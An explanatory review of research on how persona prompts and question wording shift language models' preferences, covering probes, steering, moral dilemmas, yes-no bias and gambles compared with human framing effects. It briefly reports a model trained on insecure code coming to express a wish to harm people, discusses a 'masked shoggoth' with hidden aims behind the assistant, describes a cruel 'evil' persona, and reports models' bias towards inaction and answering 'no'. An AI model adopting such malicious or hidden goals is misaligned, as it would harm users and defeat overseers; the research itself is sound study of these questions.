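A persona prompt can be a single phrase, such as "You are a lawyer", or a paragraph about someone's history, tastes and opinions. It can change the whole ranking of options, including the order of those the assistant ranks far apart, whereas rewording a question mostly changes choices that were already close.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, trace this to training, in which a model learns to continue texts by and about an enormous range of people and fictional characters. If a text describes a character who is then asked a question, the most likely continuation is roughly what that character would say. On this account, the default assistant is also a role, which developers set up with instructions and further training.

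Shanahan and colleagues liken the model to an improviser, because nothing fixes the character in advance. Their example is a game in which a chatbot "thinks of" an object and a person tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. It had never settled on one. (A reasoning model could avoid this by writing the object down in its hidden working.)

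The idea can be written as an average over the characters c that fit the text so far:

P(option A | text) = Σ P(c | text) · P(option A | c).

Suppose a helpful character picks option A 80% of the time and a spiteful one picks it 20% of the time. If the text makes the helpful character 95% likely, the model picks A 77% of the time. A rewording that lowers the helpful character's probability to 90% reduces the rate of picking A to 74%, while a persona prompt that lowers that probability to 5% reduces the rate to 23%. This weighted average describes the model's output, and Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the model stores a list of characters.

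Their article is mainly about models before developers train them to be assistants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to finished assistants. They argue that assistant training mostly refines one of the characters the model can already produce. They compare the model to a novelist, whose characters can want things the novelist doesn't. Part of their evidence is that a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a desire to harm people. This would be odd if the training taught only a coding habit, but not if it made a malicious character more likely. They leave open whether the model also has goals that belong to none of its characters.

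### How far a persona moves the answers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, measured how much a persona prompt changes a model's ranking of tasks. They showed Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, two tasks at a time and had it choose which to carry out. From these choices they fitted a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, once for the default assistant and once under each of six persona prompts. The personas included a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, a slacker who hates effort, and a man called Damien Kross, labelled "evil", who enjoys cruelty. The mathematician's least favourite tasks included writing a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends, while the slacker's favourites included saying whether sharks are mammals.

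If two personas' utilities are jointly normal, the correlation between those utilities determines the share of random task pairs that the personas rank in opposite order. The arccosine formula used for reworded questions gives this share.

| Comparison | Correlation of utilities | Random pairs ranked in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant without a prompt, and told "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.975 | 7% |
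| Mathematician and strategist | 0.51 | 33% |
| Assistant and evil | −0.146 | 55% |
| Slacker and evil | −0.27 | 59% |

The evil persona and the assistant disagree on slightly more than 50% of pairs of options, the rate expected for two unrelated rankings. The most similar of the seven personas, the mathematician and the strategist, who is bent on influence and control, still disagree on about a third of pairs.

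Gilg and colleagues picked these personas to differ from one another, so they are not typical. Of the 15 prompts in their initial survey, only the evil one produced utilities that correlated negatively with the assistant's. Personas can also have nearly the same preferences, as the simulated Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez did. The size of a persona effect therefore depends mainly on which personas the researcher compares.

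A larger and less hand-picked set appears in Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They had 15 models answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard test of moral attitudes, in the role of each of 100 personas. The models gave ratings from 0 to 5, ten times per question, at a temperature of 0.1. For persona p and question q, let μ be the average rating and σ the standard deviation across repeats. The researchers define

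moral robustness R = 1 / (average of σ over all personas and questions),

moral susceptibility S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ across personas.

Susceptibility ranged from 0.66 points to 1.04, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. Robustness ranged from about 3.3, for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models, to about 108, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the same persona answered the same question again, ratings typically varied by 0.30 points at the lowest robustness and 0.009 points at the highest. Changing the persona therefore moved the ratings at least twice as much as repeating the question did, even in the least robust models, and at least 70 times as much in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

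"Moral robustness" is too broad a name for a measure of how consistently a model gives the same rating when the prompt stays identical. The measure rises without limit as the temperature approaches zero, and a model could score very high yet change its rating whenever someone paraphrased the question. High susceptibility isn't obviously a fault, since a model that gave a monk and a hedge-fund manager the same moral views would be role-playing badly. Costa and colleagues did not compare the spread between personas with the spread between 100 real people, which would show whether the models exaggerate the differences.

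They also infer that later training determines robustness and initial training determines susceptibility, because a model's developer explains 96% of the variance in (log) robustness but has no statistically significant effect on susceptibility. However, the developer still explains 54% of the variance in susceptibility, and 15 models from six developers are too few to rule out a real effect of that size.

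### Persona against prompt wording

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of a persona and of the way the prompt describes it. They gave seven models personas with few, moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), each described in three ways. The models filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 for the three personas, and 14.7 without a persona. The persona accounted for 92% of the variance in scores, and the way it was described accounted for 0.5%.

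The 92% partly reflects the choice of personas from both ends of the scale. The 0.5% understates the prompt's effect because the statistical model assumes the prompt affects every persona equally, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. When the prompt gave symptoms as numerical ratings instead of prose, the moderate persona's average fell from 21.1 to 15.1, a considerable drop on a 36-point scale, but the strong persona's rose from 28.2 to 30.1. The questionnaire also asks about the kind of symptoms that the persona prompts describe, so a language model can score well by repeating its instructions.

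The models' self-reports were more stable than what they wrote in conversation. In 18-turn conversations, the strong persona's questionnaire score barely changed between turns 6 and 18, while the score that three other language models gave it based on the conversation fell by 3.5 points. The conversation partner asked only simple, neutral questions, which may have given the persona fewer and fewer chances to show its symptoms. Still, a model's statement that it has a trait appears to be weak evidence of how strongly it will show that trait later.

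When the persona should hardly matter, prompt format can affect a model's answers more than the persona does. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested five small open models on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with 41 personas, such as a biologist, a Republican or a young person. It repeated the tests in 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the persona, four ways of laying out the question and three temperatures. Question layout generally caused more instability than temperature. Which persona did best or worst also depended on the setting, so an experimenter who used only one format could easily report an advantage for biologists that would disappear in another format.

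The study measures correct answers, not preferences, and its most dramatic figure depends on a strict standard. In the most consistent model, 53% of the questions answered correctly by at least one persona were missed in at least one of the 48 settings. If a model had an independent 99% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting, it would have only a 62% chance of answering correctly in all 48.

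### A probe for preferences

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the same part of a model produces the choices of different personas. To investigate this, Gilg and colleagues looked inside Gemma and, for some tests, Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe estimates something from these numbers by multiplying each by a fixed weight and adding up the results:

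estimated utility = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant.

The researchers fitted the probe's weights to the default assistant's utilities for 4,000 tasks, using the activations at the marker that ends the user's message. On tasks left out of the fitting, the probe's estimates correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When a whole topic was left out, such as mathematics or fiction, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A similar probe on a separate program that only encodes a text's content did worse, so the original probe seems to detect more than the subject of the task.

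They then kept the weights fixed and added a persona prompt. The prompt changes the activations, so the same probe can give the same task a different score. If the probe measured only the assistant's preferences, its scores should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The assistant's utilities correlated with the evil persona's at −0.146, while the probe's scores correlated with them at 0.243.

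The rise from −0.146 to 0.243 overstates the probe's success, because a probe that produced pure noise under the evil persona would score about 0 and also beat the benchmark. The fair comparison is with zero, and 0.243 is clearly above that for a test of 1,000 tasks. By the same arccosine formula, a score of 0.243 corresponds to ordering about 58% of random pairs correctly.

Some of that success may come from tastes the two personas share. In a separate test, the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them. At the end of the user's message, where they also measured the transfer, the assistant-trained probe still scored the harmless versions higher under the evil persona, though by a smaller margin. It scored harmful tasks higher only on Gemma, and only when read at the end of an answer the researchers had written into the conversation. The 0.243 is therefore not good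 evidence that the probe detects a liking for cruelty.

The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six, and all 42 combinations beat the benchmark. Beating it means more where two personas have similar tastes, because a noisy probe would fall short there. But each probe also retained much of the taste of the persona it was trained on. Among the six prompted personas, a probe's scores correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona making the choices.

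The weights w also define a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs is called steering. The researchers added this multiple over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. At their strongest setting, 6% of the typical size of the activations, the default assistant chose the task where they added w about 99% of the time, compared with 1% when they reversed the signs. Averaged over the six persona prompts, the figures were 95% and 5%. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. The method worked on Gemma but not on Qwen.

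When Gilg and colleagues strengthened the direction on a task, the evil persona chose that task, even if it was a helpful one. This suggests that the direction doesn't represent obedience to the persona prompt, because strengthening it would then have pushed the persona towards the harmful task wherever they applied it. It's harder to rule out that the direction just marks a task as the one to pick, which would control choices under every persona without representing how good the task is. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on how salient a task is.

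### One chooser or several

There are at least three ways to understand a model whose choices change with its persona. It may be a single system whose preferences change with the prompt. It may contain several characters, each with its own preferences. Or it may use the same mechanism to value options under every persona, with the persona determining which options score highly.

The Gemma results count against the idea that each character has a separate mechanism. If each did, a probe trained on the assistant should predict other personas' preferences only where they share the assistant's tastes, and steering with it should fail when another persona is active. The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from training one probe on several personas. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation for a persona left out of the training rose from 0.49 with one training persona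 to 0.71 with four, as we would expect if variety helps the probe separate a shared signal from the tastes of any one character.

Results are mixed for personas created by further training. On a small Llama model, a probe trained on the assistant beat the benchmark for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the model's weights. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the correlations were −0.10 from assistant to sadist and 0.05 from sadist to assistant. They suggest that a smaller model may have to use the same mechanisms for different personas, while a larger one can keep them separate. If so, the results from Gemma may not apply to today's much larger commercial systems.

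The probe results don't easily distinguish one changeable system from a common mechanism with changeable content, since both predict transfer and successful steering. The two accounts differ mainly in whether the preferences belong to the model or to the character. Shanahan and colleagues would say the character, because they hold that the underlying model has no preferences, not even simulated ones, and that it is "role-play all the way down".

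The views differ if the single system has fixed preferences that persist under every role. Marks and colleagues illustrate this possibility with a "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. They contrast it with an operating system that runs the character like a program and has no aims for it. In a simple version of the mask idea, the assistant's preferences lie beneath every persona, so a probe's errors should lean towards them. Gilg and colleagues checked this by removing the influence of both the training persona and the active one, then correlating what remained with the utilities of each of the other personas. The correlation with the assistant was the second highest, below the mathematician's and about equal to those of two others. They conclude that there is no clear common attractor. But they tested only for a pull towards one of their seven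 personas, so they could have missed a hidden set of preferences unlike all seven.

### People who play a part

The nearest well-studied human equivalent is faking on personality questionnaires. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (Martínez and Salgado, 2021) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which people told to make a good impression raised their scores by d = 0.50 when separate groups answered honestly and dishonestly, and by 0.70 when the same people did both. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives 0.48 to 0.65 for the five major traits with separate groups, and reports that instructions to make a bad impression had two to three times the effect, which would be a d of roughly 1 to 2.

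People also change their answers on personality tests without being told to. In three meta-analyses that Martínez and Salgado describe, job applicants scored 0.30, 0.53 and 0.70 higher than people who weren't applying, though applicants may differ from other people in more than their motives. *Testing personality in student selection* avoids that problem by comparing the same 448 people's scores when little depended on the result and when a lot did. Agreeableness rose by 0.19 and emotional stability by more than 0.9.

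Going from no persona to the strong ADHD persona raised the models' scores by far more, with a d of about 3.9, but a d from repeated model runs isn't comparable with one from people. The models' scores shifted by 40% of the possible range, and the students' emotional stability scores by 12%. This comparison is still biased towards a larger shift in the models, because the students were trying to look a little better, while the prompt assigned severe symptoms. People told to answer as Damien Kross might well rank the 6,000 tasks much as Gemma did, but none of these studies tested this.

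The type of question matters for people too. Martínez and Salgado found that people have more trouble faking when they must choose between equally flattering statements. For conscientiousness, the effect of faking was 0.49 in the format most resistant to it and 1.27 in a format where a higher score on one trait always means a lower score on another. Gemma's task pairs did not pose this difficulty, since it is usually obvious which of two tasks a sadist or a slacker would choose.

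A persona prompt changes a model's choices while it is in force, but the model returns to its default in a new conversation without the prompt, so the effect is poorly described as a lasting change of preference. It is a temporary change of preference if a preference is just a disposition to choose. By that standard, though, an applicant who claims on a personality test never to lose their temper has changed personality for the length of the test. We call that faking because the applicant, like the model, behaves differently elsewhere, and the applicant usually knows it.

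Obedience explains more of the shift, because most prompts in the task experiment state which kinds of task the character likes, and Gemma could follow them as it would any other instruction. But some prompts leave the answer open. Gilg and colleagues told a model that it loved mathematics and found cheese tedious, then offered it a mathematical problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify how attractive that task should be. The persona descriptions used with the moral questionnaire also left the answers open, since they came from earlier work and weren't written to answer its 30 questions. In both cases, the models had to extrapolate from the character to the answer.

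Performance is therefore the closest of the three comparisons, and it also fits the way the ADHD personas faded over a long conversation. The comparison breaks down over the performer's own preferences, which persist during a role. An actor who plays a murderer still wants to go home after the show, and would put down the knife if it turned out to be real. Among these studies, only the search for a common attractor tested whether a model keeps comparable preferences while in a role, and it found no clear sign of them in the task choices of one medium-sized model.

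## The same choices put to people and to models

Most experiments that reworded questions for models or gave them personas included no people, so they can't show whether people would have shifted less. Fewer studies gave people and models the same items. In these, models that answer directly usually shift more than groups of people do, but part of the difference comes from comparing one model with an average over many people.

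### Moral dilemmas, inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the first experiment, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually favoured doing nothing, more often than people did. In the collective action problems, they chose the altruistic option more often than people did.

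Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. A single dilemma can't reveal it, because someone who declines to act may prefer the outcome of not acting. Researchers therefore compare situations where an outcome requires an act with situations where the same outcome doesn't. For instance, helping a roommate might mean leaving a meeting in one version and not going to one in the other.

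404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. The models were therefore more altruistic than people overall, averaging about 75% across the two situations, and much more influenced by which option required action.

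Two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, distinguished a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". The researchers kept the possible acts the same and changed which one the question asked about. Someone who would stay in a meeting while a roommate needs help should answer no to "Do you leave the meeting?" and yes to "Do you stay in the meeting?" The models often answered no to both. Reversed questions revealed a similar yes-no bias in three Qwen3.5 models.

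404 Media reports that, for everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the average gap between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap. GPT-4o may not have leaned towards "no", since an earlier preprint with the same title describes it as the exception.

As with framing gaps, opposite habits can partly cancel out in the human average, so individuals may be less consistent than the 4.6-point figure suggests. But a shared lean towards "no" would show up in the average, and the people in these experiments had little of it.

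The bias probably comes from the training that turns a model into an assistant. Dolan describes a fourth experiment with three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version that had only learned to continue text did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. But the evidence covers only one family of models, and a model without assistant training may answer some questions almost at random, which would hide a bias.

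### Taking the yes-no bias apart

A model may lean towards "no" because it is biased towards the word itself, towards whichever answer is listed last, or towards rejecting whatever the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these causes in ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million answers. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater benefit.

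The models had to say whether they approved of that course or, in a second version, whether they opposed it. The basic measure is how often a model chose the course when "yes" stood for it, minus how often it chose it when "no" did. A model that always said no would score −1. Huang also varied which answer the prompt listed first, so that

score with "yes" listed first = word effect + position effect,

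score with "no" listed first = word effect − position effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning, scored −0.91 with "yes" listed first. This is the sum of a word effect of −0.70 and a position effect of −0.21, which shows that the model favoured the answer listed last. With "no" listed first, the score would be −0.49. These scores correspond to gaps of 91 and 49 percentage points, though some of the model's replies could not be read as either answer.

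Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference for either verdict under these labels, so its large bias came from the word and its position. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, set to answer without reasoning, scored only −0.08 in the yes-no test, but with neutral labels it was 42 points more likely to choose a course of action when that meant agreeing with the question. In the yes-no test, a bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this tendency to agree.

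The bias therefore hasn't disappeared in newer models, and an ordinary check with reversed questions can miss part of it. Reasoning reduced the bias in some cases but didn't reliably remove it. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects at its highest reasoning setting, while Luna still tended to agree at every setting. Huang tested no new human participants, so the 91 points for Sonnet 4.5 can't be compared directly with the 4.6 points for people.

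Huang measured a fairly stable moral view despite large format effects. Each model also rated the two courses of action on numerical scales. In another test, it stated its decision in free text, which other models then classified. The ratings and free-text decisions agreed well, with a median correlation of 0.87. These models seem to lean consistently towards one side of many dilemmas, even when their yes-or-no answers don't show it.

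In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of omission bias, with 218 pairs of scenarios and eight models but no people. In one pair, a friend either waits for permission to kill a badly injured deer or will kill it unless told to stop. Declining to intervene leaves the deer alive in the first version and leads to its death in the second. Gemma-3-12B declined to intervene in both versions of 55% of the pairs and intervened in both versions of about 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash declined in both versions of 6% of the pairs and intervened in both versions of 23%.

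Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which model personas representing different moral philosophies disagreed, so these rates do not measure how common the bias is in ordinary questions. Across the eight models, the average rate was about 30% for the scenarios they kept and 17% for a random selection from the full set. The test also cannot distinguish omission bias from a yes-no bias. Declining to intervene always meant answering "no", so a model that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias.

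*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes another comparison, published in *NEJM AI*, in which models made clinical recommendations. The models showed human-like biases, which were in many cases larger than those of practising doctors.

### Reasoning and conversational models on the same gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. There were three basic choices: a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500, and a 10% chance of 7 or a 20% chance of 4. They varied these choices by replacing the wins with losses, reversing the order of the options, and replacing the stated odds with a list of past payoffs. They also varied whether they asked models for no explanation, a sentence or a short calculation. Each model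 answered each of 324 versions ten times at temperature 1.

The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the commercial ones) chose much like a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Their choice rates correlated with that chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while the correlations for the conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were below 0.5. The order of the options considerably affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models.

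Training in mathematical reasoning seems to account for most of this difference. The researchers compared versions of the same open model with and without such training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational group, and its mathematical version behaved like the reasoning group. But asking a conversational model for a short calculation didn't have the same effect. Most conversational models moved closer to the highest average payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation, but moved partly back when they gave a calculation.

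No commercial model chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choice rates and the human ones, and the reasoning models were further from people than the conversational models were. Even a good imitation of people would have a limited correlation, because the human choice rates seem to have varied little between versions, and sampling error can lower a correlation considerably when there is little variation to explain. When the odds were stated, the standard deviation of the human rates was only about 10 percentage points, judging by the error of the researchers' fitted model and assuming its predictions were not systematically too high or low. The researchers also chose gambles that bring out people's departures from choosing the option with the highest average payoff.

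As a group, people were more consistent than the conversational models when the order of the options changed. This suggests that the group had a weaker overall preference for a position in the list than these models did, but it doesn't show that individuals were more consistent, because Ge and colleagues calculated human consistency from the whole group's choices. Suppose half the participants always choose the option listed first and the other half always choose the one listed last. Reversing the order changes every person's choice, but each option still gets 50% of the choices, so the group looks perfectly consistent. A single conversational model that always picked the first option would look completely inconsistent.

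The comparison of gains and losses is harder still to interpret, because winning 5,000 became losing 5,000, which is a different outcome and not a new description of the same one. The consistency score is

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, averaged over the choices,

where p is the rate of choosing a given option. A chooser gets the full score by reversing every choice when wins become losses. The table applies the formula to the choice between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000.

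| Chooser | When winning | When losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the best average payoff | Gamble | Sure loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses | Sure gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Sure gain | Sure loss | 0 |
| Group that splits evenly | 50% gamble | 50% gamble | 1 |

Prospect theory predicts the pattern in the second row for people in this choice, and that pattern counts as perfect consistency. Someone who avoids risk every time gets the lowest score, even though that can be a coherent preference. Judging by the fitted model, the group probably split about evenly when choosing between losses. If that split were exactly even, the score couldn't fall below 0.5, whatever people chose for gains. The finding that people are less affected by gain-loss framing than conversational models are is therefore weak evidence about description invariance.

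The reasoning models' steadiness may not carry over to the outbreak problem. They can work out that an 80% chance of 5,000 is worth 4,000 on average, and so prefer it to 3,500 whatever order the options appear in. In the outbreak problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so the calculation favours neither and the wording could give a model a reason to choose. Models that reasoned still showed format effects on Huang's moral dilemmas, which also have no calculable answer.

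When lists of past payoffs replaced stated odds, people's choices moved towards the highest average payoff, while models' choices moved away from it and towards the human pattern. Conversational models shifted much more than commercial reasoning models. A changed choice may come from using the list correctly, because the researchers generated only 20 or 100 payoffs per list. A prize with a 10% chance has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 draws (0.9²⁰ = 0.12), and even 100 draws would not reliably distinguish a 33% chance from a 34% one.

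Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices. When the odds were stated, the exponent that describes attitudes to risk was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the commercial models, which suggests similar attitudes. But another version of the theory fitted the data about equally well and put the human exponent at 0.04, which would mean extreme risk aversion. The estimates therefore don't show whether people and models value gambles in the same way.

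### Gain-loss framing with more to read

Chandramouli and Gernand used scenarios much closer to the original outbreak problem. They gave six models scenarios about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each in both gain and loss wording. All six models answered without reasoning. In some runs, the models could first choose two, three or four of seven information cards about matters such as cost, timing and reliability. Each cell in the table gives the gap in percentage points, followed by the percentage choosing the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording.

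| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 (97/70) | 17 (98/81) | 7 (98/92) |
| GPT-4o | 41 (100/59) | 15 (99/84) | 6 (100/94) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 (83/23) | 36 (96/60) | 66 (100/34) |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 (100/38) | 11 (100/89) | 4 (100/96) |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 (98/28) | 2 (98/97) | 10 (100/90) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 (84/5) | 44 (99/55) | 32 (99/68) |

Without cards, every model shifted in the usual human direction. Two cards reduced the gap in all six models, but GPT-4o-mini's gap was larger with four cards than with none. With cards, the gap differed between paraphrases by at most 12 points for four models and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by 35 to 48 for GPT-4o-mini. Without cards, it differed between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

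The smaller gaps don't necessarily mean that information made the models less sensitive to wording. Most cards gave reasons against the gamble. With gain wording, the models already chose the safe option in nearly every run, so those reasons could make safe choices more common only with loss wording, which would narrow the gap. The cards also restated the outcomes in both gain and loss terms, and choosing cards added a step to the conversation. A fairer test would use cards that favour each option equally.

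With cards, most of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, the outbreak described by deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs with cards, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. This scenario closely resembles the textbook problem, so the models may have been reproducing an answer from their training texts. The explicit mention of deaths is another possible cause.

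The researchers also surveyed 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards before each of four choices. When students had opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a difference of 19 points before rounding. When they had opened more cards, there was no clear difference between the two wordings.

Chandramouli and Gernand don't compare the 19 points with the models' 27 to 79, because the two tests differ in several ways. The students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses. The loss scenarios always came last, when students may have been tired. The differences in topic and order could therefore have produced part of the 19 points, or hidden part of a larger effect.

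The students also chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one in 28% of the gain scenarios but 54% of the loss scenarios, so the 19-point gap compares different mixes of people. Counting all decisions avoids this problem. By the reported counts, students took the safe option in 67% of gain decisions (266 of 396) and 56% of loss decisions (221 of 396), a gap of 11 points. This gap still mixes the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order. The larger human experiments found gaps of roughly 22 to 28 points for the standard problem, which is a better estimate of how people respond. Most of the models tested without cards had clearly larger gaps.

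### When nearly every run gives the same answer

Some early model experiments could not produce a comparable effect size, because nearly every run gave the same answer. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, repeated studies from Many Labs 2 on GPT-3.5. They called the pattern a "correct answer" effect, since the model answered questions of opinion, such as whether to push a large man onto railway tracks to save five people, as if they had a correct answer. Telling the model to answer as someone of a random age, race, religion and education didn't restore the variety.

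A model can give the same answer in nearly every run and still change it when the options are reordered. When GPT-3.5 reported its politics on a scale ending in "strongly conservative", it chose that option in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the scale, it chose "strongly liberal", now the last option, in 99.3% of 1,030 runs.

Near-uniform answers also occur in later models. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) repeated Many Labs experiments on GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen. In some cases, it couldn't calculate an effect because of the same "correct answer" problem or because the model gave no usable data.

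This uniformity can greatly distort a comparison of choice gaps. Among the students who read little, 69% took the safe option under one wording and 49% under another, a gap of 20 points. A model that always gave the answer most people prefer would take it 100% and 0% of the time, a gap of 100 points. Across all the students' decisions, the figures were 67% and 56%, a gap of 11 points. The same model would take the safe option every time, so its gap would be zero. Neither result would show how sensitive the model was to the wording compared with an individual person.

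The moral judgments of early chatbots also resembled human preferences taken to an extreme. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed in some respects. The models' preferences also seemed more uncompromising than people's. People's average preferences may be milder partly because individuals with strong but opposing views offset each other.

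Models can also react to changes that people ignore. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2024) changed survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options. It also added typing errors, which have little effect on people. The models often failed to follow the human pattern, and even those that did could be sensitive to the typing errors. So when a rewording shifts a model's answers in the same direction as people's, the cause may not be the same.

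### Repeating many experiments at once

Larger replication projects reduce the risk of drawing conclusions from one unusual item. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated dozens of psychology experiments on GPT-4. According to this summary, the model reproduced 73% to 81% of the published main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one condition changes the effect of another. The model often produced larger effects than people did, and it sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

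Those extra effects make the success rates less impressive. Journals favour results that confirm predictions, so a model could reproduce most published main effects if it responded to nearly every manipulation in the direction a reader would expect. It would also produce effects where people show none, as GPT-4 sometimes did. The lower rate for interactions is consistent with this, because their direction is harder to guess. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the original articles.

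*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) lists similar projects. Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict 476 treatment effects from 70 survey experiments, and it was less accurate for under-represented groups. In another, Claude 3.5 played more than 19,000 personas to reproduce 133 effects from 45 studies, and did poorly on interaction effects. These projects are fairly good evidence that models can often predict which way people's choices will shift. They are much weaker evidence of how far a model's own choices would shift, especially when it answers as a persona.

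Asking people and models identical questions doesn't always make the comparison fairer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had received. It acknowledged that a model's preference for certain labels or positions could influence its answers, and included additional tests for this. Varying the order of the options for models removes much of that influence, but the comparison is then fair only if people also saw both orders.

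The table compares the main results. A match is "good" if people and models received the same items with the same change, even if the human result is a group average.

| Change in the question | Effect in people | Effect in models | Same direction? | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording (Chandramouli and Gernand) | 19 points after reading at most one card, 11 over all decisions | 27 to 79 points without cards | Yes | Poor: students saw each topic in only one wording, in a fixed order |
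| Asking about the opposite act (Cheung and colleagues) | 4.6 points on average | 9.8 to 33.7 points, mostly towards "no" | Unclear: no direction reported for people | Good: same everyday dilemmas |
| Whether altruism requires action (Cheung and colleagues) | Close to none | About 49 points towards inaction | No | Good: same dilemmas |
| Order of two gambles (Ge and colleagues) | Small for the group | Large in conversational models, close to none in reasoning models | Unclear: the score ignores direction | Fair: opposite habits can cancel within the human group |
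| Wins replaced by losses (Ge and colleagues) | Less change in the score than in conversational models | Large in conversational models, small in reasoning models | Unclear: the score ignores direction | Poor as a test of framing: the outcomes change |
| Odds replaced by past payoffs (Ge and colleagues) | Towards the highest average payoff | Away from it, especially in conversational models | No | Fair: short lists can mislead any chooser |
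| Reversed political scale (Park and colleagues) | Not tested | Nearly every answer moved to the opposite end | Unknown | None: only the model saw the reversed scale |
| Many published manipulations (*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*) | As originally published | 73% to 81% of main effects reproduced, often larger | Mostly | Fair: the model may have read the studies |

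## Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind

Conversational models often shift further than groups of people do when both answer the same questions. One might conclude that models have no preferences, only reactions to prompts. According to the parity argument, this doesn't follow:

1. People's preferences shift with wording, cues and circumstances.
2. We still credit people with preferences.
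3. The shifts in models are similar in the respects that matter.
4. So instability alone does not show that models lack preferences.

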